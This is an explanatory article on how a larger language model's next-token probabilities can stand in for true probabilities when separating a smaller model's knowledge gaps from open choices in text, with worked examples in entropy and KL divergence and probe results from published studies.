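# Using a larger language model as a stand-in for true probabilities when measuring a smaller model's uncertainty

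## What makes a language model's uncertainty right, and why can text alone not show it?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities make up the model's next-token distribution. Sometimes nearly all of the probability is on one token, and sometimes it is spread over hundreds. It may be spread widely because the model lacks a fact, or because a writer could continue the text in many ways. The difference matters because language models usually generate text by drawing tokens at random from these distributions. A random draw from a wide distribution does no harm when many continuations would be acceptable, but it often produces a falsehood when only one is true.

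Knowing how often each token really follows the text would help tell the causes of a model's uncertainty apart, but nobody has those numbers for ordinary prose. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) instead ran a much larger model on the same text and treated its probabilities as an approximation to the true ones. Where the larger model was confident, they attributed the smaller model's uncertainty to missing knowledge. How well the larger model's probabilities substitute for the true ones depends on what the true probabilities are and why ordinary text does not reveal them.

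### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty is usually divided into *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and could be removed by more data or a better model, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains for any predictor given the same context because several continuations are possible. Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate the difference with two prompts about a lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in ___", the next token is nearly fixed because Vänern is in Sweden, and a model that spreads its probability over several countries lacks that fact. After "Vänern is ___", the next word could be "a", "the", "located" or many others, and more knowledge would not determine which. Even the longer prompt leaves some aleatoric uncertainty, because Vänern is also the largest lake in the European Union and some texts will say that instead.

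*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares calling a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail when you know no Swahili. In both situations, the person faces two options with even odds. A dictionary would show that the word means head, but no reference book can tell the person how the coin will land. Since 50% for each option correctly reports the person's uncertainty in both situations, a single probability distribution does not record which one the person is in.

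Language models have this problem at every token. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) imagine the request "Tell me about digit 5641 of π". A model may give a low probability to "That is 7" because it has not learned the digit, or because there are many other reasonable replies, such as a remark that the digit is odd.

### Entropy, log loss and KL divergence

The target model is the smaller model whose uncertainty is being measured, and its context is all the text it has received so far. For a given context, the true distribution *p* is how often each token would come next in the population of text that the model imitates, and *q* is the target model's own next-token distribution.

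Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over all tokens y. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is 2 bits when four tokens share the probability equally.

Log loss scores a prediction once the next token is known. It equals −log₂ q(y), where y is that token and q(y) is the probability the model gave it. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the token 50%, 2 bits at 25%, and about 6.6 bits at 1%. Training a language model on text means lowering its average log loss.

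How large will the log loss be on average, if tokens follow p while the model predicts q? For any token, −log q(y) equals −log p(y) + log(p(y)/q(y)), because the two log p(y) terms cancel. Averaging both sides over p gives

expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p||q), with KL(p||q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

The last term is the KL divergence, the extra expected log loss from predicting with q when tokens follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of p and epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence. Averaged over all contexts, the entropy of p is the irreducible loss, or floor, that even a perfect predictor would incur, and the KL divergence is the reducible loss.

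A model's uncertainty is right, in this sense, when its predicted probabilities q match the true probabilities p. More confidence is not better in itself. If a passage has four possible continuations, all equally common, the model should give each one 25%. Putting 90% on one of them is an error that more training should correct.

### Two prompts with the same numbers

Suppose a target model gives 25% to each of four tokens in two cases. In case A, the prompt is "Vänern is the largest lake in ___" and the four tokens are Sweden, Norway, Finland and Denmark. For simplicity, assume that every text in the population continues with Sweden. In case B, the text is an accurate log of cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack. The next token is a suit, and the four suits follow equally often.

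| | Case A: the lake | Case B: the card |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction q | 25% on each of four | 25% on each of four |
| Entropy of q | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Expected log loss | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Predictions of 25% that come true, over many such prompts | one in four | one in four |
| True distribution p | 100% on one | 25% on each of four |
| Entropy of p | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| KL(p\|\|q) | 2 bits | 0 bits |

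An observer can measure the values in the upper rows from the model and the text, and these are the same for the lake and the card. The spread of the losses doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because every token that can occur has a loss of exactly 2 bits in both. Only the rows that involve p differ, with the knowledge gap making up all of the loss on the lake and none of the loss on the card.

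Tomov and colleagues prove that for any prediction q over K answers, not only an even split over four, one possible true distribution p makes the KL divergence zero and another makes it at least log K. The divergence is zero if p equals q. If the correct answer is always the one the model gave the lowest probability, that probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K. For example, a model that gives 97% to one answer and 1% to each of three others may be exactly right about a slightly random process. But if one of the 1% answers is the only correct one, the divergence is about 6.6 bits. So no formula that uses only q, including entropy, can measure epistemic uncertainty in general.

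### Calibrated but ignorant

Calibration is the usual test of whether stated probabilities can be trusted. A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ahdritz and colleagues describe language models as remarkably well calibrated on question answering. But the lake and the card show that calibration is weaker evidence than it seems that a model's uncertainty is right. Over many questions like the lake, each with four candidates and one right answer, a model that gives every candidate 25% is calibrated, because exactly a quarter of the candidates are right. In the same way, a student can be perfectly calibrated on a multiple-choice paper without reading the questions, by marking every option "25% likely", provided each letter is correct equally often.

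Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the extreme case for text, a predictor that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, this predictor gives "the" 5% after "largest lake in", and 5% again straight after another "the". It is fully calibrated, because it makes the same prediction everywhere and that prediction matches the overall frequencies. But its reducible loss is all the information that contexts carry about next tokens. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, make the same point for yes-or-no questions. If half the cases are certain to be yes and half are certain to be no, always answering "50%" is calibrated, but its loss is one bit per case higher than that of a predictor that can tell the two kinds of case apart.

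What calibration does provide is a reading of the reducible loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reason as follows. Collect all the contexts in which a fully calibrated model outputs one particular distribution q. By the definition of calibration, the tokens that follow those contexts have frequencies q. The average log loss over that collection is then simply the entropy of q. Do this for every distribution the model outputs, and its total loss turns out to equal the average entropy of its own predictions. Since the total loss is also the floor plus the reducible loss,

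reducible loss = average entropy of q − floor.

The average entropy of q is the uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who sees only the model's prediction. The floor is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees the entire context and knows the population perfectly. The difference between them is the information about the next token that the context contains but the model's prediction leaves out (the conditional mutual information I(Y; X | q), where X is the context and Y is the next token). Lacking this information is a fair definition of not knowing something, so the reducible loss of a calibrated model counts as epistemic.

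If a model is miscalibrated, part of its reducible loss comes from the miscalibration. For example, if a model says 90% wherever 70% would be accurate, a simple correction to its stated probabilities would lower its loss without it learning anything new about any context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how much such corrections reduced the loss. The reduction was under 1% of the estimated reducible loss for small models that they trained to predict text character by character, and under 0.34% of the original log loss for 45 checkpoints from four public model families. The second figure is a share of total loss, so it could be a larger share of the reducible loss. Still, calibration error seems to be minor for models of this type.

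The formula does not solve the measurement problem. The average entropy of q is easy to compute, but the floor is not, and for real text researchers have only estimates of it. Even an exact value for the floor would not show which prompts have the gaps. In an equal mix of lake prompts and card prompts, the model's average entropy is 2 bits, the floor is 1 bit and the reducible loss is 1 bit, but these averages don't identify which prompts are the lake prompts.

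Johnson and colleagues point out that a calibrated model only has to be right on average over each group of inputs it fails to tell apart. It may predict 50% heads because a coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish coins that favour heads from coins that favour tails by the same margin. In the second case, its prediction is wrong for every coin. They note that one can put a lower bound on the resulting error, but that an upper bound is difficult. This makes sense because finding a feature that separates the coins shows that the model was missing something, while failing to find one may just mean that nobody looked in the right place.

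### One token per context

If the same context were repeated a few times, we could easily tell the lake from the card without any theory, just by comparing the continuations. The lake prompt would continue with "Sweden" every time, while the suit of a second card would match the first only a quarter of the time.

Each position in a document has only one next token, the one the author wrote, and the author does not write the passage again under the same conditions. The same context could occur in another document, and very short ones such as "Vänern is" must recur often. But the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> strings of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for a typical twenty-token passage to appear twice, and current models process thousands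 of tokens at a time. When a long passage does recur, it has usually been copied, as with a licence text or a famous quotation. The continuation is then copied too, so the repetition gives no new evidence about what else a writer might have put.

No statistical method can make up for the lack of repetition without assumptions. Suppose that in one population of texts, the next token for each context was drawn at random once and then fixed, so that every context has a single correct next token. In a second population, the token is drawn again from the same distribution each time the context appears. If no context appears twice in the sample, the two populations produce data with identical statistics, even though the entropy of p is zero for every context in the first and may be large in the second. A method that is valid for every possible population therefore has to allow for both zero and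 large entropy.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies this problem for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the next token is "Sweden", where the goal is to estimate the probability of a yes given the input. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows when the problem can be solved. Suppose there are n independent examples, and M different inputs account for most of the probability. If M is much larger than n², nearly every input appears at most once, and no assumption-free confidence interval for an input's true average outcome can shrink towards zero width, however large n becomes. If M is much smaller than n², the intervals can shrink, at a best rate of M<sup>1/4</sup>/n<sup>1/2</sup>. This holds even when most inputs never appear in the sample, because a modest number of repeats is enough to check a predictor's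 average error.

Text is far on the wrong side of this boundary. For a training set of ten trillion tokens, n² is 10<sup>26</sup>. If writers had only ten plausible choices at each position, there would already be 10<sup>26</sup> possible contexts of 26 tokens, and each further token would multiply that number by ten. The theorem assumes independent examples, but successive positions in a book are not independent, so it applies to text only by analogy, though the underlying obstacle is the same.

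Assuming that similar contexts have similar continuations gets around this problem, because a model can then pool them. Every language model depends on some assumption of this kind, but the data cannot show that the assumption is true. Johnson and colleagues fitted several standard uncertainty methods to an artificial problem whose true probabilities varied more sharply than the methods allowed for. Even with plenty of data, two of them (an ensemble of networks and a Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that assumes a certain smoothness) settled on wrong answers with very little uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues propose collecting two independent responses to each input, which restores the missing repetition. This can be done when experts label images, but ordinary prose provides only one author's continuation of each passage.

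Even with only a single token observed in each context, ordinary text can show which of two models is closer to the true distribution p, on average, and by how many bits. The true distribution has the lowest expected log loss, and this minimum is the same for both models when they are scored on the same text. Subtracting one model's average loss from the other's therefore cancels the minimum and leaves the difference between their average KL divergences from p. Text alone cannot show how far the better model is from p.

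### Why question answering avoids the problem

Most research on uncertainty in language models has used questions with one right answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explain in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the truth is easier to establish for question answering than for vaguer tasks such as summarising. Even short answers can be worded in different ways, but a model that alternates between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain about anything important. Their method therefore samples several answers, groups those that mean the same and computes entropy over the groups. In one of their illustrations, a model gives 50% to "Paris", 40% to "It's Paris" and 10% to "London". The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three strings and 0.33 over the two meanings.

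If we ignore differences in wording and only one meaning is correct, p has all its probability on one answer and its entropy is zero. The KL divergence is then −log q(correct answer), which is the log loss, and anyone with an answer key can compute it. Tomov and colleagues show that the entropy of the model's prediction is a good warning sign in this case. If it is high, no answer has a high probability, including the correct one, so the loss must be high. Low entropy is less conclusive, since the model may be confidently wrong. But a model with a low average loss cannot be confidently wrong very often, so its low-entropy predictions usually have a small KL divergence.

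All of this assumes that each question has a single right answer. Ahdritz and colleagues remark that uncertainty in such settings is "effectively always epistemic", meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. One can go further and say that the choice of test has removed the other kind, aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the model knows the subject. Type 1 diabetes is a lack of insulin, so a model that is unsure which hormone is missing has something to learn. Tomov and colleagues contrast this with the question of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers, with different frequencies. A model that divides its probability among them may have learned the subject well.

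Goloburda, Nakov and colleagues (2026) show this effect in *Why Don't You Know?* with matched versions of 539 questions, one with a single correct answer and another that accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". They ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models and scored how well each method picked out the wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. All 16 did worse on the questions with several answers, though still better than chance. The smallest fall in the average score was from 0.511 to 0.386, and the largest, from 0.611 to 0.262, was for prompting the model to state its confidence in words. The comparison is imperfect because a question that accepts any of several answers is probably also easier. The questions are also short and factual, while running prose has open choices in almost every sentence.

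### True for which texts, and given what?

"How often each token would follow this context" contains two choices that are easy to overlook.

A true distribution p exists only for a particular body of English, because the same opening words have different continuations in encyclopedias, chat logs and fiction. It also describes what people write, which may not be true. If most texts in the population repeat a popular mistake, p assigns most of the probability to the mistake, and a model with zero KL divergence from p will repeat it too. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that false statements in the training data are a separate source of errors, though they expect it to be the smaller one. And when a long context occurs only once, how often each continuation follows it can only be defined over an imagined supply of further texts with the same beginning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede in a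 footnote that weather forecasts raise the same problem, since tomorrow happens only once and it is not very clear what a 50% chance of rain tomorrow means.

The other choice is what information the context includes. A die roll is the standard example of pure chance, yet *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the outcome becomes determined if one can measure all the relevant physical quantities. On this view, the roll is random only relative to a description that omits those quantities. In text, likewise, many cities could follow "Her flight landed in ___", but if an earlier paragraph mentioned her ticket to Lisbon, Lisbon gets most of the probability, even though the flight is the same.

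Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, give "What will the temperature be tomorrow?" as a question whose uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, whatever the amount of training data. They are right that more training data would not remove this uncertainty, but adding this evening's forecast to the prompt would remove most of it. More training examples bring the model's distribution q closer to the true distribution p, whereas more context replaces p with a different distribution. *JUCAL* (2026) describes adding context as reformulating the problem, for instance by measuring additional features of each case. Dai and colleagues did the opposite in simulated cases with known probabilities, raising the irreducible error by hiding more of each case from the predictor.

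Averaged over texts, a longer context usually lowers the floor and cannot raise it, but it can raise the floor for a single passage. For example, if "In the novel's redrawn Scandinavia" is added before the lake prompt, Sweden becomes a less certain answer.

Whether a token is knowable depends on the context. The true distribution over the next token is different given a whole page than given only its last sentence, so a model that reads the page and a model that reads only the sentence can assign different probabilities without either being wrong.

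## How does a larger model take the place of the true probabilities?

The true distribution depends on the context, so two models can only be compared fairly if both receive the same text. Researchers run a human-written document through the target model q and a larger model r, and record both next-token distributions at every position. The document stays fixed, so neither model's guesses become part of the context. They then substitute r for the true distribution p in each formula. The entropy of p becomes the entropy of r, which anyone with access to the model can compute, and KL(p||q) becomes KL(r||q).

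This assumes that r is closer to p than q is, and close enough that the difference between r and p has little effect on the measurement. Ahdritz and colleagues justify the assumption with scaling laws, which describe the regular fall in log loss as model size and training increase.

Some researchers use the term "proxy model" for the opposite arrangement. In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a small model to imitate a large one whose internal workings users cannot inspect, then use the imitation to estimate the large model's uncertainty. Their small model approximates what the large model would write, whereas the stand-in r approximates what the population of texts contains.

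### Labelling tokens by entropy

The original version of the method needs only the two entropies. In the main experiments of Ahdritz and colleagues, the target was LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and the stand-in was LLaMA 30B or 65B. They also paired Llama 2 7B with its 70B version, and the 1.4B and 12B models of the open Pythia family. Their default procedure has five steps:

1. Choose text that is in neither model's training data.
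2. Run both models over it and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the positions where the target's entropy is at least 2 bits (an even choice among four tokens) and less than 3 (an even choice among eight).
4. Label a position "epistemic-like" if the stand-in's entropy is below 0.2 bits, and "aleatoric-like" if it is within 0.1 bits of the target's. Discard the rest.
5. Group the positions by the token just before them. In each group, discard random positions from the larger class until the two classes are about equal.

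If the stand-in's entropy is below 0.2 bits, it gives a single token a probability of at least about 97%. Suppose the target's entropy at a position is 2.4 bits. The position counts as epistemic-like if the stand-in's entropy there is 0.1 bits, and as aleatoric-like if it is 2.35 bits. If the stand-in's entropy is 1.3 bits, the position is left out of the dataset.

One epistemic-like example comes from an article about a 1924 election in the German state of Anhalt, cut off after "the 36 members of the Landtag of the". LLaMA 7B's prediction of what came next was uncertain, while LLaMA 30B's was confident.

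The stand-in's entropy has to be near zero to isolate the target's missing knowledge. A fall from 3 bits to 1 would also show that the stand-in knows more, but Ahdritz and colleagues explain in their blog post about the work that such cases are mixtures. If the stand-in is accurate, its remaining bit is an open choice, and only the rest of the target's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. When the stand-in's entropy is near zero, almost no open choice is left, so nearly all of the target's uncertainty is epistemic.

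### What the filters prevent

The labels are the correct answers for probes, which are small classifiers meant to predict the label from the target model's internal activations without running the larger model. Most of the filtering is meant to stop a probe from succeeding for a trivial reason.

The choice of text, by contrast, protects the labels themselves. A stand-in that has memorised a passage will give every word a high probability, including words the author could easily have replaced. The blog post shows this with a Wikipedia passage about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. LLaMA 7B was far less certain than LLaMA 30B about the first name of Oppenheimer's supervisor, Max Born, and its top guesses were "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert", which reflects a gap in factual knowledge. But the models also differed widely on the wording of a remark that an examiner reportedly made after Oppenheimer's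 oral exam, which nobody could have worked out from the preceding text. Ahdritz and colleagues note that the larger model seems to be familiar with the quotation.

For the LLaMA experiments, Ahdritz and colleagues therefore collected 71,586 Wikipedia articles (about 18.5 million tokens) created between the models' training cutoff and June 2023. They selected articles by creation date because a recently edited article may consist mostly of older text, which is in LLaMA's training data. They also used the held-out parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. Where possible, they wanted formats familiar to both models, so that the target's uncertainty would reflect the content and not an unfamiliar layout.

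The entropy band is needed because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated. Where the target is very unsure, the stand-in usually is too, so a probe tested on all positions could do well by outputting the target's own entropy. Little of this correlation remains within a band one bit wide. For LLaMA 7B and 65B, the best threshold on the target's entropy had an AUROC of 0.54. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.) The band has an upper limit because the stand-in's entropy becomes less likely to be near zero as the target's entropy rises.

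The gap between the classes removes borderline cases. With a single cutoff at 1 bit, positions with stand-in entropies of 0.95 and 1.05 would get opposite labels although they hardly differ. Leaving out the middle gives a clean proof of concept, but a probe tested this way is not ready for use, because someone running only the small model cannot tell which positions to leave out. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore also built versions without a gap, with cutoffs at 1, 0.5 and 0.2 bits.

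Class balancing is needed because near-zero stand-in entropies are rare within the band. Most values lie close to the target's own entropy, so a classifier could answer "aleatoric-like" every time and usually be right. After balancing, that strategy is right half the time. But balancing also sets the share of knowledge gaps at one half, so the dataset no longer shows how common they are in real text.

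Balancing separately for each preceding token also keeps a probe from relying on that token alone. Almost anything can follow a full stop, so any model's entropy tends to be high there, while the first fragment of a long name may leave only one possible ending. Without this balancing, a probe could learn a list of such tokens and ignore the rest of the context. Suppose the token "of" comes before 900 aleatoric-like positions and 100 epistemic-like ones. The procedure discards about 800 of the 900, so "of" no longer helps predict the label. Ahdritz and colleagues checked this by training a classifier on the preceding token alone, and for LLaMA 7B and 65B it also had an AUROC of 0.54. They acknowledge that combinations of two tokens could still reveal the label, which is one reason they also tested their probes on other kinds of text.

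This filtering improves the test for a probe, but it leaves an unrepresentative sample of the text. It keeps only a small fraction of the epistemic-like tokens that comparing the two entropies would find.

### What each label covers

Each model can be sure or unsure, which gives four cases.

| | Stand-in sure | Stand-in unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Target unsure** | "Epistemic-like": the target lacks something the stand-in has learned | "Aleatoric-like": open choices, facts that neither model knows, and mixtures |
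| **Target sure** | No label: usually both favour the right token, but the target may be confidently wrong | No label: the target may be overconfident, or may know something the stand-in does not |

The aleatoric-like class contains much more than aleatoric uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues call it a catch-all because it includes every position where the stand-in's uncertainty is about as high as the target's, whatever the reason. For example, the opening of an article about Anastas Ngjela breaks off at what appears to be the start of his date of death. LLaMA 30B had high uncertainty about the next token, so the position counts as aleatoric-like, although a date of death is a matter of record. A better stand-in would predict more such facts confidently, so fewer of these positions would be classed as aleatoric-like. This is one reason Ahdritz and colleagues want the best large model available.

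So the "epistemic-like" label deserves more trust than the "aleatoric-like" one. An "epistemic-like" label is evidence that the token was predictable from its context, provided the stand-in had not memorised the passage. An "aleatoric-like" label only means that this particular stand-in could not predict it.

The data contain no examples for the bottom row of the table, because Ahdritz and colleagues report results only for entropy bands from 1 bit to 4 bits, which exclude cases where the target is nearly certain. Suppose that after "Vänern is the largest lake in", the target gives Norway 97% and Sweden 1%, while the stand-in gives Sweden 97% and Norway 1%. Both entropies are close to zero, so comparing them would not reveal the target's error. Ahdritz and colleagues justify the omission by assuming that the target is fairly well calibrated and rarely "delusionally confident". That is reasonable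 for a model that was only trained to predict text, since log loss penalizes confident errors heavily and training therefore reduces them. But users are also least likely to notice these errors, because the model's probabilities give no sign of them.

### Measuring the gap with KL divergence

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the stand-in differently. Instead of sorting positions into two classes, they calculate a number of bits or nats at each context. They were comparing groups of similar models, so they average over the S targets in a group:

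e(x) = (1/S) Σ KL(r<sub>x</sub>||q<sub>s,x</sub>),

where x is the context, the sum runs over the targets s, and S is 2 or 3. If the next token really followed r, then e(x) would be the targets' average reducible loss at that context.

This version needs no bands or gap. Suppose the stand-in divides its probability equally between "Sweden" and "the" (as in "the European Union") after the lake prompt, while the target gives 25% each to "Sweden", "the", "Norway" and "Finland". The stand-in's entropy is 1 bit and the target's is 2, so the labelling procedure discards the position as a mixture. KL(r||q) is 1 bit, which is the target's extra loss from not ruling out "Norway" and "Finland". KL(r||q) also gives a value for the confident error about Norway, about 6.3 bits if both models give 1% each to "Finland" and "Denmark".

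Ravanbakhsh and colleagues applied the measure to five groups of targets:

| Targets | Target sizes (parameters) | Stand-in | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own character-level models | 0.86 to 51 million | BLT-7B | Lower log loss than EvaByte |
| Pythia | 14 to 410 million | MPT-30B | Lower log loss than GPT-NeoX-20B and DCLM-7B |
| DataDecide | 7 to 598 million | OLMo-7B | Kept, with no comparison reported |
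| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.5 to 14 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | Larger model of the same family |
| Delphi | 0.4 to 9.7 billion | Delphi 25B | Larger model of the same family |

Log loss is a sensible basis for the choice because the candidate with the lower average loss on the same text is probably closer to the true distribution overall, though not necessarily in every context. For Pythia, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the candidates on 16 passages of recent web text, then left those passages out of the scoring so that the winner wouldn't be judged partly on the text used to choose it.

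They took the recent text from an August 2026 web crawl and kept only pages that mentioned a date between June and August. They warn that such pages can still contain older quotations and boilerplate, so some memorised text may remain. They sampled 32 positions from each passage, all with at least 64 tokens of context before them. This produced 1,280 test contexts for each public family, far fewer than the millions of tokens in the Wikipedia set.

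The size of the stand-in relative to the target also matters. If q and r were the same model, KL(r||q) would be zero everywhere, however inaccurate that model was. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left out the largest DataDecide model, with 1.28 billion parameters, because the quality of the stand-in becomes less certain as the targets approach it in size. OLMo-7B is more than five times as large as that model. They kept the largest Delphi target, although Delphi 25B is only about 2.6 times as large. Judged by size alone, the quality of the stand-in is therefore less certain for that target than for the DataDecide model they left out.

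A KL divergence also requires the two models to have the same vocabulary, because each term of the sum compares r(y) with q(y) for the same token y. If r gives any probability to a token that q cannot produce, the divergence is infinite. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore aligned the vocabularies. For the public models, they removed output slots that correspond to no token. BLT-7B needed a further correction because it can output special tokens as well as bytes, while their character-level models have only the 256 byte values. They used BLT's probabilities conditional on the next output being a byte. For example, if BLT gave 2% to special tokens, they would divide the remaining probabilities by 0.98.

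Entropies can be compared across different vocabularies, because each model's entropy is a single number. Ahdritz and colleagues used models with a shared vocabulary for convenience and say that the method does not require it. The KL version does require a shared vocabulary, which limits the choice of stand-ins. On the recent web text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base predicted much better than Qwen2.5-72B, with a log loss of 0.334 nats per byte against 0.395. But DeepSeek and Qwen models divide text into different tokens, so the KL version cannot compare them directly.

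### Equal entropies, different predictions

The entropy label and the KL divergence can lead to opposite conclusions about the same position. Suppose there are eight possible tokens, A to H. The target gives 24% to each of A, B, C and D, and 1% to each of E, F, G and H. The stand-in gives 1% to each of the first four and 24% to each of the last four.

| | A to D, each | E to H, each | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
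| Target q | 24% | 1% | 2.24 bits |
| Stand-in r | 1% | 24% | 2.24 bits |

The target's entropy is in the band from 2 to 3 bits and the stand-in's entropy equals it, so the position passes the filter as "aleatoric-like". The KL divergence is

KL(r||q) = 4 × 0.24 × log₂(0.24/0.01) + 4 × 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.24) ≈ 4.2 bits,

which is a very large gap. A to D might be common English first names and E to H common Finnish ones, in a story whose setting only the larger model has recognised. Both models face an open choice among about four names, but the target has the wrong four.

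Ahdritz and colleagues tried a measure that would catch this, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of q and r from the midpoint between them. Its maximum is 1 bit, and here it is about 0.76 bits. They stayed with entropy because it was the simplest option and their classifiers predicted it accurately. Those are good reasons if the goal is a predictable label, but they don't show that the label captures everything the target is missing.

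The entropy label also doesn't show how large the gap is between the target and the stand-in. For example, a target that gives 60% to one token and 5% to each of eight others has an entropy of about 2.2 bits. If the stand-in puts all its probability on the 60% token, KL(r||q) is 0.7 bits, and if it puts all its probability on one of the 5% tokens, KL(r||q) is 4.3 bits. Both positions are labelled "epistemic-like", although in the first the target already gives the stand-in's token the highest probability.

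If the target is fully calibrated and the stand-in is right, contexts like the A-to-H example can make up at most 1 in 24 of the contexts where the target makes this particular prediction. Calibration requires tokens E to H to follow in 4% of all contexts with this prediction, but they follow 96% of the time in contexts like the example, and 0.04/0.96 is 1/24. At this limit, E to H never follow in the other 23 of every 24 contexts, and A to D are equally likely there.

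In those 23 contexts, the entropy of the target's prediction is 0.24 bits above the true entropy, while the KL divergence is only 0.06 bits. In the remaining context, the entropies are equal and the divergence is 4.2 bits. The entropy difference and the KL divergence both average 0.23 bits over all 24 contexts. These averages must agree for any calibrated target, because its reducible loss, which is the average KL divergence, equals the average entropy of its predictions minus the floor. If the stand-in is accurate, comparing entropies is therefore enough to measure a calibrated model's average reducible loss, but finding the contexts where that loss occurs requires comparing the probabilities token by token.

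## Can a small model tell where the larger one would be confident?

Labeling a token "epistemic-like" requires running the larger model, and people usually choose a small model to avoid running a large one. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore used probes, which take only the small model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) as input. A probe needs the larger model's labels only during training. Afterwards, it could flag likely knowledge gaps with almost no extra computation. Ahdritz and colleagues also concluded more broadly that language models "know what is *knowable*", but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probes work.

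### Training and testing the probes

A language model processes its context in a series of layers (32 in LLaMA 7B), each of which computes new activations from the previous layer's. Ahdritz and colleagues recorded one layer's activations at every labelled position and trained a probe to output the label, leaving LLaMA itself unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. They also trained non-linear probes with one hidden layer of 2,048 units, which can respond to combinations of activations. They kept 2,900 of the new Wikipedia articles for deciding when to stop training and another 2,900 for the test.

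The main baseline was the best possible threshold on the target's own entropy. The probes had an advantage over this baseline because they had trained on the new articles and LLaMA 7B had not. To offset this, Ahdritz and colleagues retrained the target's final layer to match the larger model's predictions, then looked for the best entropy threshold again. The AUROCs below are for Wikipedia positions where the target's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, with probes on a middle layer.

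| Target and stand-in | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Entropy threshold | Entropy threshold after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, 30B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA 7B, 65B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B, 12B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

With LLaMA 65B as the stand-in, the linear probe gave the right label 85% of the time. Ten non-linear probes trained from different random seeds had AUROCs within 0.002 of each other, so chance in training made little difference. Results were similar with Llama 2. Linear probes on the last layer of its 7B version had AUROCs of 0.91, 0.90 and 0.87 in the entropy bands starting at 1, 2 and 3 bits, and 0.90 on the chat-tuned version.

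Restricting the test to a narrow entropy band deliberately weakens the threshold. The difference between 0.54 and 0.93 therefore shows that the activations contain information that the entropy lacks, but it doesn't show how much a probe would add in ordinary use, where entropy is more informative.

The probes did not depend much on which larger model supplied the labels. A linear probe trained on LLaMA 30B's labels scored 0.87 on LLaMA 65B's labels, while one trained on the 65B labels scored 0.88 (both on the last layer). For non-linear probes, the scores were 0.89 and 0.92. This is reassuring, but the two larger models share an architecture and training data, so they probably share many gaps.

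All of these models date from 2023. Ahdritz and colleagues wanted to try much larger stand-ins but were unsure whether these would make the task easier or harder. A better stand-in makes the labels more accurate, but it also captures subtler regularities, such as obscure idioms and archaic verb forms, and a small model may contain no sign that these are predictable.

### Other kinds of text

A probe could do well on Wikipedia by learning habits of encyclopedia writing, so Ahdritz and colleagues tested their Wikipedia-trained linear probes on other text without further training.

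| Target and stand-in | Code | European Parliament proceedings | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, 30B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B, 65B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B, 12B | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Every score is lower than on Wikipedia but higher than the entropy threshold's score on the same text, which was between 0.51 and 0.61. The parliamentary set is small and multilingual, and its results varied more from probe to probe.

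The choice of layer had a larger effect here than on Wikipedia. With LLaMA 30B as the stand-in, moving the linear probe from the middle layer to the last lowered its score by 0.04 on Wikipedia but by 0.14 on the parliamentary proceedings. For Pythia, the middle layer scored slightly higher on Wikipedia but the last layer scored higher on code (0.75 against 0.67), so choosing a layer by its Wikipedia score would have given the worse one for code.

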